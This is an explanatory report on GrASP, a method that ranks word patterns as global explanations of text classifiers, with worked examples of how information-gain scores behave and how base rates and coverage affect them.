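# Pattern-based global explanations of text classifiers: what information-gain scores show and do not show

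## What is a pattern-based global explanation of a text classifier?

A pattern-based global explanation of a text classifier is a ranked list of word patterns, each shown with the class it tends to accompany and some numbers for how closely the two are associated. The list gives people a readable overview of how the classifier treats texts in general. The best documented method for producing such lists is GrASP (Greedy Augmented Sequential Patterns), an algorithm that Eyal Shnarch and colleagues published in 2017. Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues (2022) describe its first public implementation, a software library, in *GrASP*.

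A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, classifies each message as "spam" or "legitimate". Most classifiers learn from a dataset of texts whose classes are already known. A training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs mostly match those classes. A text's true label is its class in the dataset, usually assigned by a person. Its predicted label is the class the trained classifier gives it. When the two labels differ, either the classifier or the person who labeled the text may be wrong.

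One public dataset for this task, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SMS Spam Collection* (2012), holds 5,574 text messages from several sources. Its parts add up to 747 spam messages and 4,827 legitimate ones, so 13.4% of the collection is spam. This is the base rate of spam, meaning its share of all texts, whether or not they match a pattern. Most figures about a classifier are hard to interpret without the base rate. A program that labeled every message in this collection legitimate would be right 86.6% of the time but catch no spam.

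### Local and global explanations

People can read some classifiers directly, such as a short list of rules, but not a neural network, because its output depends on a very large number of learned numerical weights, none of which has an obvious meaning alone. The field of explainable AI tries to put the workings of such programs into a form people can inspect.

A global explanation describes a classifier's behaviour over many texts, whereas a local explanation concerns a single prediction. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) illustrates the difference with an email filter. For one email, a local explanation might point to the phrase "claim your prize" and a high number of links. A global explanation would list the features that influence the filter's spam predictions across all emails, such as the words "free" and "winner" and the heavy use of exclamation marks. *ProToMEx*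 (2026), which builds its explanations from topics, also uses the term for an explanation of the classifier's general behaviour for a whole class, "without reference to a specific instance".

Global explanations have had less attention than local ones. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) classifies 50 papers, 46 on local explanations and 4 on global ones. Part of that gap comes from the survey's scope, which included work that justifies predictions and excluded work on understanding a model's behaviour in general.

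Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are readable by design, such as a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022) point out in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* that the tree is its own global explanation, while the path one text takes through it is a local one. For an opaque model, someone has to construct an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. A GrASP list that a researcher draws up for an existing neural classifier is global and post-hoc.

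The same patterns can also be part of a readable model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use them in a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up a learned weight for each pattern a text matches and converts the sum into a probability. These weights belong to the classifier itself. A post-hoc list has no such weights and is separate from the classifier, connected to it only through the labels.

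*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) requires a classifier to supply both a written justification for each text and a set of plain-language rules for the whole model. A language model then receives those rules as part of its instructions, so the global explanation is also an input to the classifier. Whether the language model follows the rules on a given text still needs to be tested.

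### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be good in two quite different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. (NLP stands for natural language processing.)

An explanation can be convincing or useful without reflecting how the classifier produced its output. A developer could train a second program on explanations that people wrote, and have it produce a sentence of justification for each of the classifier's outputs. The sentences would sound right because the training rewards that, but they need not reflect what happened inside the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks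 when it is wrong. People using this tool would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct outputs, even though the highlighted text would have played no particular part in any output.

An explanation can also be true to the model but too complex to be useful to people. For example, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that hardly anyone could understand a path through a decision tree with fifteen questions.

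Asking people whether an explanation looks right can only measure its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge its faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They apply the same warning to models that are supposedly readable by design, whose readability also has to be checked. They also think faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as a strict yes or no, because every explanation simplifies and so must go wrong somewhere. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, Sun (2026) treats measuring those degrees as an open problem, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions.

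A pattern list can seem plausible even when it does not describe what the classifier learned. Anyone who has received spam would find a list headed by "free" and "prize" plausible, and would find it just as plausible if the classifier had learned to respond to phone numbers instead.

### A pattern and its matches

Before GrASP searches for patterns, it labels every word with descriptions called attributes. *GReedy Augmented Sequential Patterns*, the library's documentation by Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues, gives the example of "misfortune", whose attributes include "the exact word *misfortune*", "noun", "negative sentiment" and "a kind of state". The sentiment comes from a fixed word list, and "a kind of state" comes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. A pattern is an ordered sequence of such attributes, and a text either matches it or does not.

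Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues give an example of a pattern from the SMS data in which a positive-sentiment word is closely followed by a determiner (a word such as "a" or "the") and then by a proper noun. One spam message contains the phrase "awarded a SiPix Digital Camera". It matches the pattern because "awarded" is the positive word, "a" is the determiner and "SiPix" is the proper noun.

The words a pattern matches need not be adjacent. Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of *GrASP*, set the matching words in bold. In "WIN a FREE Bluetooth Headset", the pattern matches "WIN", "a" and "Bluetooth" and skips "FREE". In "Free! Call The Mobile Update", it matches "Free", "The" and "Mobile" and skips the exclamation mark and "Call". The three messages share almost no vocabulary, so a list of single words would need several entries to cover them and would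 not show what they have in common.

The order and combination of words can also change what a match means. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use the pattern "nothing" followed, within two words, by a positive word. It matches "nothing delicious in this dinner", where the positive word alone would suggest praise.

Matching a pattern does not prove which class a text belongs to. A friend's message that she "loved the Odeon" also contains a positive word, a determiner and a proper noun. The important measure is how often the pattern occurs in each class, which the table accompanying a pattern list reports.

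### How to read a row of the table

Suppose a collection has 1,000 messages, 200 spam and 800 legitimate, so the base rate of spam is 20%. Suppose also that the SiPix pattern matches as follows.

| | Spam | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the pattern | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Does not match | 110 | 770 | 880 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The GrASP library would condense these counts into one row:

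| Pattern | Class | #Pos | #Neg | Coverage | Score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive word, then determiner, then proper noun (small gaps allowed) | Pos | 90 | 30 | 0.120 | 0.146 | 0.750 | 0.450 | 0.563 |

"Pos" and "Neg" are only names for the two lists of texts that the user supplies. Here the user has put spam in the positive list. #Pos and #Neg count the texts in each list that match the pattern. The class column shows the class GrASP assigns to the pattern, which is the one with more matches. Here that is spam, with 90 matches to 30.

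Coverage is the share of all texts that match the pattern, whatever their class. If 120 out of 1,000 texts match, coverage is 0.12. A pattern can be striking even if it matches very few texts.

Unless the user chooses another criterion, a pattern's score is its information gain, which is the average fall in uncertainty about a text's class from learning whether the text matches the pattern. In this collection, the uncertainty is 0.722 bits beforehand and 0.576 bits on average afterwards, so the gain is 0.146 bits.

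Precision is the share of matching texts that belong to the credited class, here 90 out of 120, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the credited class that matches the pattern, here 90 of the 200 spam messages, or 0.45. A rule that marked every matching message as spam would be right three times out of four and would miss more than half of the spam. F1 combines precision and recall into one number (twice their product, divided by their sum) and is high only when both are high.

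Precision always refers to the credited class, which can confuse a reader who expects it to refer to the positive class. *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) studied a forum where people recount a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In a sample of 5,000 comments, the word "because" closely followed by "you" matched 101 comments that sided with the poster (the positive class) and 166 that did not. GrASP credited the pattern to the negative class, so the precision in the table is 166 out of 267, or 0.622.

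The row does not list the base rate, which helps in interpreting the score, but readers can calculate it from the sizes of the two lists. The library's documentation has a row for words of the type "Jesus", which match 199 of 477 positive texts and 34 of 386 negative ones. Its precision (0.854) and coverage (0.270) are both higher than in the invented spam row, but its score is lower, at 0.107. In the documentation's data, 55.3% of all texts are positive, so a match raises that share by about 30 percentage points. In the spam example, a match raises the share of spam by 55 points, from 20% to 75%.

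### Whose labels?

GrASP needs only two lists of texts. It has no access to the classifier, and the user chooses the criterion for which texts go in each list.

The lists can be based on the true labels, with messages that people marked as spam in one list and the rest in the other, or on the labels that the classifier predicted. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues did both for the Reddit posts and comments, taking the predicted labels from classifiers they had built on BERT, a neural language model. The resulting tables have the same columns and often similar patterns, but only the table for the predicted labels describes a classifier's behavior. A researcher could compute the table for the true labels before anybody had trained a classifier.

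The two lists can also separate a model's successes from its failures. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues took about 13,000 sentences that a program had translated from English into German and that people had scored for quality. They put the best quarter in the positive list and the worst quarter in the negative list. Sixty patterns had a precision of at least 80% for the good translations, and several of them matched software instructions such as "select Control > Test Movie". Bad translations were harder to characterise. Only 16 patterns had a precision above 60%, which is modest because the base rate was 50% by construction. One of these was an adjective followed by two nouns, as in "new blog entry", where the translation depends on whether "new" describes the blog or the entry. The instruction patterns also led the researchers to notice that their data came from just two fields, reviews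 and information technology, so the patterns revealed something about the dataset as well as the translation program.

In a pattern table, the information-gain score indicates how strongly a pattern is associated with the labels. The two match counts, compared with the base rate of each class, show which class the pattern favours. No column directly shows whether the classifier relies on the pattern, because a pattern can accompany a predicted label while the classifier responds to something else in the same texts.

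## How does GrASP find its patterns?

GrASP builds patterns by starting with single attributes, keeping the ones that best separate two sets of texts, and lengthening them one attribute at a time, dropping the weaker candidates after each round. Shnarch, Levy and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *GrASP: Rich Patterns for Argumentation Mining*. They were working at IBM on software that assists people in debates and wanted to find claims and evidence in ordinary prose. Single words don't reliably identify either. One of their example claims is "Opponents often argue that the open primary is unconstitutional". In another, a professor "suggested that affirmative action devalues" what the people it selects have achieved. In a third, a majority "stated that the First Amendment does not guarantee" a right to offend others. These three claims share hardly any words except "that", but in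 each of them somebody expresses a view, followed by "that" and the topic under debate.

### Two sets of texts

GrASP searches for differences between the positive and negative texts, so its patterns depend on the negative texts as much as on the positive ones.

Shnarch, Choshen and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Expressive Rules Provide Explainability and Assist Human Experts Grasping New Domains*, used this to explore unlabeled collections. They treated the new collection as the positive set and 50,000 news sentences as the negative set. Alternatively, they split the collection into clusters automatically and compared one cluster with the rest. They warn that comparing legal contracts with news would mostly yield legal jargon, which would hide the types of commitment an expert might be looking for.

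Results on the SMS spam data show how much the choice of negative set can matter. A simulated expert used 100 labeled messages to select the most useful patterns from each list. The selected patterns reached 51% precision and 79% recall when the negative set was news, and 93% precision and 73% recall when both the positive and negative sets came from the SMS messages.

### Annotating the words

GrASP then attaches attributes to every word. For "argue", the 2017 version records the word itself, its part of speech, its place at the root of the sentence's grammatical tree, and its presence in a list of words typical of claims. It also records hypernyms, which are broader terms from WordNet, such as "state" and "express". Hypernyms are included because the other attributes are often too narrow or too broad. The exact word "argue" doesn't match "suggested" or "stated", while "verb" matches nearly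 every sentence. The hypernym "express" covers all three verbs and excludes most others.

Automatic annotation makes mistakes, which carry over into the patterns. The library has to guess which sense of a word the writer meant before it can look up the hypernyms. In the sample annotations in Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' documentation, the "Kingdom" of "United Kingdom" is labelled as a kind of biological group. In a complaint about a restaurant, "eating" has the hypernyms "corrode" and "damage". A pattern that includes "a type of damage" could therefore match a sentence about eating a meal.

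### Choosing the alphabet

A large collection produces many thousands of different attributes. GrASP reduces them to a short list, which it calls the alphabet, in three steps.

GrASP first drops every attribute that occurs in less than 0.5% of the texts. In a collection of 80,500 sentences, it keeps only attributes that appear in about 400 or more. It then ranks the remaining attributes by information gain and goes down the ranking, skipping any attribute that largely duplicates one it has already chosen.

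GrASP measures duplication between two attributes by normalised mutual information, which is calculated without the class labels. It measures how much you learn about whether a text matches one attribute from knowing whether it matches the other, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The threshold is 0.5. Suppose two attributes each match 100 texts out of 1,000. If they share 70 of those texts, the score is 0.41 and GrASP can keep both. If they share 80, the score is 0.55 and GrASP discards the attribute with the lower information gain.

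The best 100 attributes left after these steps form the alphabet. Shnarch, Levy and colleagues point out that the alphabet is informative even before any patterns are built from it. When they searched for sentences that report evidence from studies, the attribute "percentage" scored very high. When they searched for evidence from experts, "person" and "organisation" ranked high. None of these three attributes was in the alphabet when they searched for claims.

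### Growing the patterns

Each member of the alphabet is a pattern of length one. GrASP extends a pattern in two ways. Growing to the right adds another word, so `[noun]` becomes `[noun] [object]`, a noun followed later by a grammatical object. Growing inside adds a condition to the last word, so `[noun]` becomes `[noun, object]`, a single word that is both. All the words in a match must fall within a ten-word window.

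After each round, GrASP pools the new patterns with the old ones, ranks them all by information gain, removes near-duplicates as before, and keeps the best 100. The final list usually contains both short and long patterns.

The 2017 paper is inconsistent about which patterns grow in the next round. In its prose, GrASP grows only patterns that it selected in earlier rounds, but in its pseudocode, it grows every candidate from the previous round. With 100 patterns, 100 attributes and two ways to grow, the prose version has to score at most 20,000 new candidates a round. The pseudocode version would have to score 20,000 at first, then 4 million, 800 million and 160 billion, less any duplicates. The researchers almost certainly ran something closer to the prose version, and in 2020 Shnarch and colleagues also described a step that keeps only the top patterns after each round.

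This kind of search is greedy, meaning it keeps the best options at each step and never returns to the ones it dropped. This saves a great deal of computing but misses strong combinations whose shorter beginnings scored badly.

The 2017 experiments used one set of values throughout:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Minimum share of texts in which an attribute occurs | 0.005 |
| Highest normalised mutual information with an attribute or pattern already chosen | 0.5 |
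| Size of the alphabet (k1) | 100 |
| Patterns kept after each round (k2) | 100 |
| Maximum length of a pattern | 5 |
| Window, in words | 10 |

The researchers chose these values after a quick analysis of ten topics from their claim data, and report that tuning the values for each task gave better results. The public library uses the same six values as defaults.

### One pattern, grown by hand

The three claims above are enough to follow a pattern as it grows. They need some negative texts for contrast, and four invented ones will do:

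- "The committee stated its opening hours."
- "The spokesman argued that it was late."
- "A guide suggested that visitors bring an umbrella."
- "The open primary took place in June."

The pattern starts as the single attribute `[express]`, which stands for any verb of expressing. It matches all three claims and the first three of the other sentences. Growing the pattern to the right with "that" excludes the sentence about opening hours. Growing it to the right again, with a noun, excludes the sentence about the spokesman, because no noun follows "that" there. The last step grows the pattern inside by requiring the noun to belong to the topic under debate, which excludes the sentence about the visitors and their umbrella.

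| Pattern | Claims matched (of 3) | Other sentences matched (of 4) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[express]` | 3 | 3 | 0.128 |
| `[express] [that]` | 3 | 2 | 0.292 |
| `[express] [that] [noun]` | 3 | 1 | 0.522 |
| `[express] [that] [noun, topic]` | 3 | 0 | 0.985 |

The finished pattern has three parts and four attributes. In the claims, it matches "argue that … primary", "suggested that … action" and "stated that … Amendment". The topic alone would not have distinguished the claims, since the sentence about June also mentions the open primary.

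Lengthening a pattern can only remove matches, because every text that matches the longer pattern also matches the shorter one. The score rises when the lost matches come mostly from one class, as they do here. On real data, many additions remove matches among claims and other sentences alike, and the longer pattern then scores lower than the shorter one.

Shnarch, Levy and colleagues give a longer version as an example of what GrASP may find: `[noun] [express] [that] [noun, topic] [sentiment]`. It has five words but six attributes. GrASP adds one attribute per round, and the library's documentation also counts length in attributes, so a search with a maximum length of five could not have produced it. GrASP never adds a word on the left, so the pattern would also have had to start from `[noun]`. That attribute would be unlikely to score well by itself, because nearly every sentence contains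 a noun.

### The 2017 experiments

The main test used 547 Wikipedia articles in which people had marked claims and evidence on 58 debatable topics. The claim data had 80,500 sentences, of which only 2.5% were positive. The researchers trained on 57 topics, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. They measured precision among the top-ranked sentences, averaged over topics, because a person preparing for a debate will look only at the first few results.

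GrASP was compared with four other systems. The first was naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, applied to single words. The second used basic patterns, which are unbroken sequences of parts of speech and common function words. The third was a convolutional neural network, a type of model that was standard for short texts at the time. The fourth used single attributes from GrASP's own alphabet without combining them into larger patterns.

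| System | Claims, top 5 | Claims, top 20 | Expert evidence, top 5 | Study evidence, top 5 | Study evidence, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 13.8% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Basic patterns | 21.4% | 12.7% | 16.5% | 18.3% | 12.8% |
| Neural network | 25.5% | 16.9% | 18.2% | 26.5% | 18.4% |
| GrASP alphabet only | 30.0% | 22.8% | 25.8% | 30.5% | 21.1% |
| GrASP | 41.7% | 27.0% | 29.0% | 35.4% | 20.0% |

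On claims, about two of GrASP's top five sentences were correct, compared with one in forty for sentences chosen at random. The comparison with the neural network is now of historical interest, because the network predates BERT and its successors. It also lacked the linguistic attributes that GrASP had. Comparing full patterns with the alphabet of single attributes is more informative, because both systems had the same information and only one could combine it. Combining attributes raised precision in the top five from 30.0% to 41.7% on claims. The gain was smaller and not statistically significant for the two kinds of evidence, and among the top 20 sentences for study evidence, single attributes did slightly better.

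Two further tests on the claim data each removed one constraint on how patterns match. When a pattern's words could match anywhere in the sentence instead of within ten words of each other, precision in the top five fell by 10.3 points, almost to the level of single attributes. When the words could match in any order, precision fell by 7.6 points. Much of the information in these patterns therefore comes from the order and closeness of their words.

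The team also compared GrASP with a system that IBM researchers had designed specifically to detect claims, using a second collection with 1,387 claims on 33 topics. GrASP's patterns alone did about as well as the team's reproduction of that system (32.7% against 30.9% in the top five). Combining the two raised the figure to 40%, so each captured something the other missed.

### How a pattern comes to count for a class

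Information gain measures how well a pattern separates the classes, regardless of which class it favours, so the ranked list can include patterns that make a claim less likely. All of these results depended on a logistic regression that used the patterns to make predictions. It learned a positive weight for a pattern if a match made a claim more likely, and a negative weight if a match made it less likely.

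Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give a small example with restaurant reviews. The sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant" matches four patterns:

| Pattern | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| A positive word | +1.2 |
| "hot" followed by "sausages" | +0.5 |
| "nothing" | −0.4 |
| "nothing" followed by a positive word | −0.9 |

The regression adds these weights to a constant, here −0.1, and gets a total *z* of 0.3. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns this total into a probability of 0.574, so the regression classifies the review as positive. The two patterns with "nothing" outweigh the positive word "better". Without the sausages, the total would be −0.2 and the probability 0.45, so the regression would classify the review as negative.

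Unlike the algorithm published in 2017, the library also prints a class next to each pattern. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni classified texts with the regression instead of these classes, because a text often matches several patterns with different classes and GrASP provides no way to resolve the conflict.

The printed class is the one with more matches, regardless of the regression's weights. This report calls this rule majority-count labelling. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues warn that it can mislead when one class is much more common than the other.

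On the 2017 claim data, a pattern would have needed a precision above 50%, twenty times the base rate, to count as a sign of a claim. Even the regression's top five sentences had a lower precision than that, so the rule would probably have labelled most of the useful patterns as signs of non-claims.

### What the 2022 library added

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues kept the search and gave users more control over it. One new option limits how many words a match may skip and, when set, replaces the window. With a limit of two, the pattern grown by hand above would still match "argue that the open primary", which skips "the" and "open". The five-word version would fail on the same sentence because it has to skip four words.

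Users can also replace information gain with another criterion, either one they write themselves or an F-score. The general F-score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F_β = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*)

When β is 1, precision and recall count equally, and the result is the F1 in the library's tables. Smaller values favour precision. Shnarch and colleagues preferred them in 2020 because precise patterns tend to be more specific and informative.

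With a very small β, a rare but precise pattern can rank above a common one that is less precise. In the invented spam collection, the SiPix pattern had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.45, so its score at β = 0.05 is 0.749. A pattern that matched just two spam messages and nothing else would score 0.802. Information gain would rank the SiPix pattern higher, at 0.146 bits compared with 0.005 for the rare pattern.

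A minimum coverage, another of the new options, guards against this by excluding patterns that match too small a share of the texts, whatever their score. The library applies no minimum unless the user sets one.

Other functions tidy the list after the search. One removes specialised patterns that a more general pattern already covers. For example, every text with a full stop followed by a number also contains a number, so the longer pattern may add nothing. The user can remove all such patterns, or only those that score lower than the general one on a chosen measure such as precision. The filter inside the search instead compares the texts that two patterns match, regardless of how the patterns are defined.

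Another function translates patterns into English. It turns a WordNet code for communication followed by a code for numbers into "A type of communication (n), closely followed by a number". Users can also define their own attributes, as the IBM team had done with its lists of argumentative words. A web page displays the finished list, and clicking on a pattern shows the texts it matches, with the matching words highlighted. Reading these texts is the quickest way to find out what a pattern refers to, for example that "a type of damage" matches text about dinner.

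### What the library found in arguments

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried the library on a task close to the original one. Their training data paired 4,065 sentences with debate topics, and each pair was labeled for whether the sentence was valid evidence on the topic. They added a list of argumentative words as a custom attribute, allowed two skipped words, and asked for 100 patterns ranked by information gain.

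The top pattern was a single word with two attributes: the text "that" and the part-of-speech tag for a preposition. The tagging program gives this tag to the "that" in "evidence suggests that", but not to the "that" in "that house". IBM researchers had already reported in 2017 that "that" signals argumentative content, and had used it to find claims without labeled data. GrASP found the same word from the labels alone. This is good evidence that the search can recover a real regularity, although this case is easy because the word is common and the specialists knew what to look for.

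Several other patterns concerned research. One pattern, a number closely followed by "study", matched "one study", "Two major studies" and "a 25 year longitudinal study". Another, an argumentative word followed by a verb and then "that", matched "Evidence suggests that" and "data indicate that". It also matched "Poll in 2002 found that", skipping the date. A third, a preposition followed by a verb and a word for risk, matched phrases such as "in reducing the risk" and "more than tripled the risk". These two phrases describe opposite results, but both are typical of sentences that people had accepted as evidence.

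## What does an information-gain score measure?

An information-gain score measures how much, on average, knowing whether a text matches a pattern reduces uncertainty about the text's class. Researchers had used the measure for years before GrASP to choose words for text classifiers, and what they learned about its behavior also applies to pattern lists.

### Entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, which are easiest to understand by thinking about sending messages. Moore (2001), in the tutorial slides *Information Gain*, considers a long series of the letters A, B, C and D in which half are A, a quarter are B, and an eighth each are C and D. Using two binary digits for every letter takes 2 bits per letter. Using 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D takes an average of 1.75 bits, because the most common letter has the shortest code. No code can have a lower average for these letters,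 and this minimum is their entropy.

For two classes, where *p* is the share of texts in one of them, the formula is:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit when the two classes are equally common, 0.469 bits when one class has 90% of the texts, and 0 when one class has them all. A code can use less than one binary digit per label on average by encoding many labels together.

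Information gain compares the entropy of the labels before and after a split into matching and non-matching texts. If *c* is the pattern's coverage, then:

IG = H(all texts) − [*c* × H(matching texts) + (1 − *c*) × H(other texts)]

In lecture notes on decision trees, Riddle (1998) describes the information-gain score as the number of bits saved when encoding the class of an arbitrary text.

### The documentation's example, recalculated

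Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues give enough figures in the documentation to check the score of the pattern "a type of jesus" by hand.

| | Positive | Negative | Total | Share positive | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the pattern | 199 | 34 | 233 | 85.4% | 0.600 |
| Does not match | 278 | 352 | 630 | 44.1% | 0.990 |
| All texts | 477 | 386 | 863 | 55.3% | 0.992 |

The average entropy after the split is (233/863) × 0.5995 + (630/863) × 0.9900, or 0.8846 bits. Subtracting this from 0.9920 leaves 0.1074, which matches the score of 0.10736560 listed in the documentation. The match also shows that the score is in bits, which the documentation doesn't state. With natural logarithms, the score would have been 0.074.

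Sending all 863 labels in a message would take at least 856 bits. If the recipient already knew which texts matched the pattern, 763 bits would be enough. The pattern therefore saves 93 bits in total, or 0.107 bits per text.

### The score has no sign

If the user swapped the two lists, so that the 477 positive texts were labelled negative and the negative texts positive, the score would still be 0.107. Entropy depends on how uneven the classes are and is the same whichever class is larger. A group that is 85% positive and a group that is 85% negative both have an entropy of about 0.6 bits.

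Reversing a pattern's condition does not change its score. "Contains no word of the type Jesus" splits the texts into the same two groups as the original pattern, so it also scores 0.107. Its matches are 44.1% positive, below the base rate of 55.3%, so it is evidence for the negative class.

Zheng, Wu and Srihari (2004), in *Feature Selection for Text Categorization on Imbalanced Data*, call information gain a two-sided measure. This means it is never negative, and it is high both for features that indicate membership of a class and for features that indicate non-membership. Chi-square, a standard statistic for how far a set of counts departs from what chance would produce, is also two-sided. A one-sided measure is positive for features that indicate membership and negative for features that indicate non-membership. One example is the logarithm of the odds ratio, which compares the odds of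 finding a word in each class. Zheng and colleagues also proposed a signed version of information gain, which has the same size but adds a plus or minus sign to show whether a feature indicates membership or non-membership.

Words typical of a class and words typical of everything else are both useful features. Forman (2003), in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification*, gives the example of looking for his own home page among web search results, where the words "boxer" and "champion" quickly rule out the many results about the boxer George Foreman. In an experiment on computer science abstracts, he varied the weight of the two kinds of feature and concluded that the first mainly helps precision and the second recall.

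An information-gain score has no sign to show which class a pattern favors. This does not harm a classifier trained on the features, because it learns the direction during training. It matters more for a person reading a ranked list, where two patterns may have nearly equal scores but opposite implications. The class column in the library's table only partly solves this, because it does not account for the base rate.

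### Common patterns score higher than rare ones

Suppose another pattern in the same 863 texts matched 20 positive texts and no negative ones. Its precision would be perfect, but its score would be only 0.020. A match removes all uncertainty about a text's class, but only 2.3% of the texts match. For the other 843, uncertainty rises slightly, from 0.992 to 0.995 bits, because removing 20 positive texts leaves the classes closer in size.

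The table compares the documented pattern with four invented ones in the same collection.

| Positive texts matched | Negative texts matched | Precision for the positive class | Coverage | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 34 | 85.4% | 27.0% | 0.107 |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 11.6% | 0.108 |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 2.3% | 0.020 |
| 300 | 180 | 62.5% | 55.6% | 0.019 |
| 477 | 386 | 55.3% | 100% | 0 |

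A flawless pattern needs 100 matches to score as high as the documented one, which is wrong 34 times. A broad, weak pattern whose precision is only seven points above the base rate scores almost as high as the flawless pattern with 20 matches. Information gain suits someone who wants a broad account of the data better than someone who wants striking, reliable phrases, who would order these rows differently.

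A pattern can match every text and still score zero, as the last row shows, because a match then gives no information about a text's class. The score is also exactly zero whenever the matching texts have the same class shares as the whole collection, although in a finite sample a meaningless pattern will usually get a small positive score by chance.

*A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* (Yang and Pedersen, 1997) found that a term's information-gain score correlated strongly with the number of documents containing it. The study compared five ways of choosing which words a text classifier should use, and information gain and chi-square worked best. Using information gain to remove up to 98% of the distinct terms in a collection of Reuters news stories improved the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar known texts.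 Keeping only the most common terms instead worked about as well. Mutual information did poorly, partly because it favours rare terms.

Choosing words by frequency alone did much worse in Forman's tests. In one example, the task was to pick out 50 papers on probabilistic machine learning from 1,800 computer science abstracts. After he removed the most common words, the 100 most frequent of those left were mostly unrelated to the topic or more typical of the other papers. To have a high information gain, a word must be frequent enough and also occur at different rates in the two classes.

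Coverage also limits how much a pattern's score can rise when the pattern is extended. Any extension of "a type of jesus" matches a subset of the same 233 texts. At best, an extension would keep all 199 positive texts and drop all 34 negative ones, scoring 0.237. Zimmermann and Nijssen explain in *Supervised Pattern Mining and Applications to Prediction* that this kind of limit exists for a family of measures, including information gain and chi-square. These measures are convex functions of the two match counts, so they peak at an extreme, where the pattern matches texts from only one class. An exhaustive search can skip all of a pattern's extensions if the limit shows that none of them can reach the top of the list, but GrASP's greedy search doesn't make this check.

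### The ceiling depends on the base rate

The highest possible score is the entropy of the labels, because a pattern cannot remove more uncertainty than the labels have. With two equally common classes, the maximum is 1 bit. In the SMS spam collection, where 13.4% of messages are spam, it is 0.568 bits. In the claim data that Shnarch, Levy and colleagues used in 2017, where 2.5% of sentences are positive, even a pattern that identified every claim without error would score 0.169 bits.

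Raw scores from datasets with different base rates are therefore not comparable. A score of 0.05 bits would be 30% of the available uncertainty in the claim data, but 5% in the documentation's 863 texts.

Dividing the score by the label entropy solves this problem because it gives the share of the uncertainty that the pattern removes. The documented pattern removes 0.107 of 0.992 bits, or 10.8%. The invented SiPix pattern from the spam example removes 0.146 of 0.722 bits, or 20.3%.

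The SiPix pattern can also show how well this works. It matched 45% of the spam and 3.75% of the legitimate messages. Suppose these two rates stayed the same while the proportion of spam in the collection changed:

| Base rate of spam | Entropy of the labels | Information gain | Share of entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.189 | 18.9% |
| 20% | 0.722 | 0.146 | 20.3% |
| 2.5% | 0.169 | 0.027 | 16.2% |

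The pattern behaves identically in all three collections, but its raw score is seven times higher in the first than in the last. After division, the three scores are close but still not equal, so small differences between normalised scores from different datasets mean little.

Dividing every score in a list by the same number does not change the list's order. It is useful for comparing two lists, such as one from true labels and one from predicted labels, when the classifier predicts a class more or less often than people assigned it.

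### What happens when one class is rare

An uneven base rate also affects the order within a list. In a set of 1,000 texts where 25 are positive, the same 2.5% as in the claim data, a pattern that matches 10 positive texts and nothing else scores 0.057, while one that matches 10 negative texts and no positive ones scores 0.0004. Those negative texts were already 97.5% likely to be negative, so the match removes little uncertainty. To reach 0.057, a pattern for the negative class would have to match about 780 of the 975 negative texts and no positive ones, and few phrases are that common.

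Zheng and colleagues saw this in 58 categories of Reuters news, each containing between 0.1% and 7% of the training stories. In the largest category, the highest information gain was 0.057 for a word indicating membership and 0.022 for a word indicating non-membership. In the smallest, the figures were 0.004 and 0.0004. They also selected 50 words per category by chi-square, which is also two-sided. In 56 of the 58 categories, none of the selected words indicated non-membership, and in each of the other two, only one did.

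A two-sided measure mixes evidence for and against a class in proportions that depend on the base rate, and these may not be the best proportions for a classifier. Zheng and colleagues tested this by choosing the mix deliberately. With 50 words and a naive Bayes classifier, ordinary information gain reached an F1 of 0.692, and a version restricted to words that indicate membership reached 0.668. The best mix for each category reached 0.762, but this is an upper limit because they used the test stories to find it. When they chose the mix from the training stories alone, using a signed measure related to chi-square, they reached 0.740, compared with 0.670 for the same measure restricted to words that indicate membership. Logistic regression gained less, going from 0.738 to 0.758.

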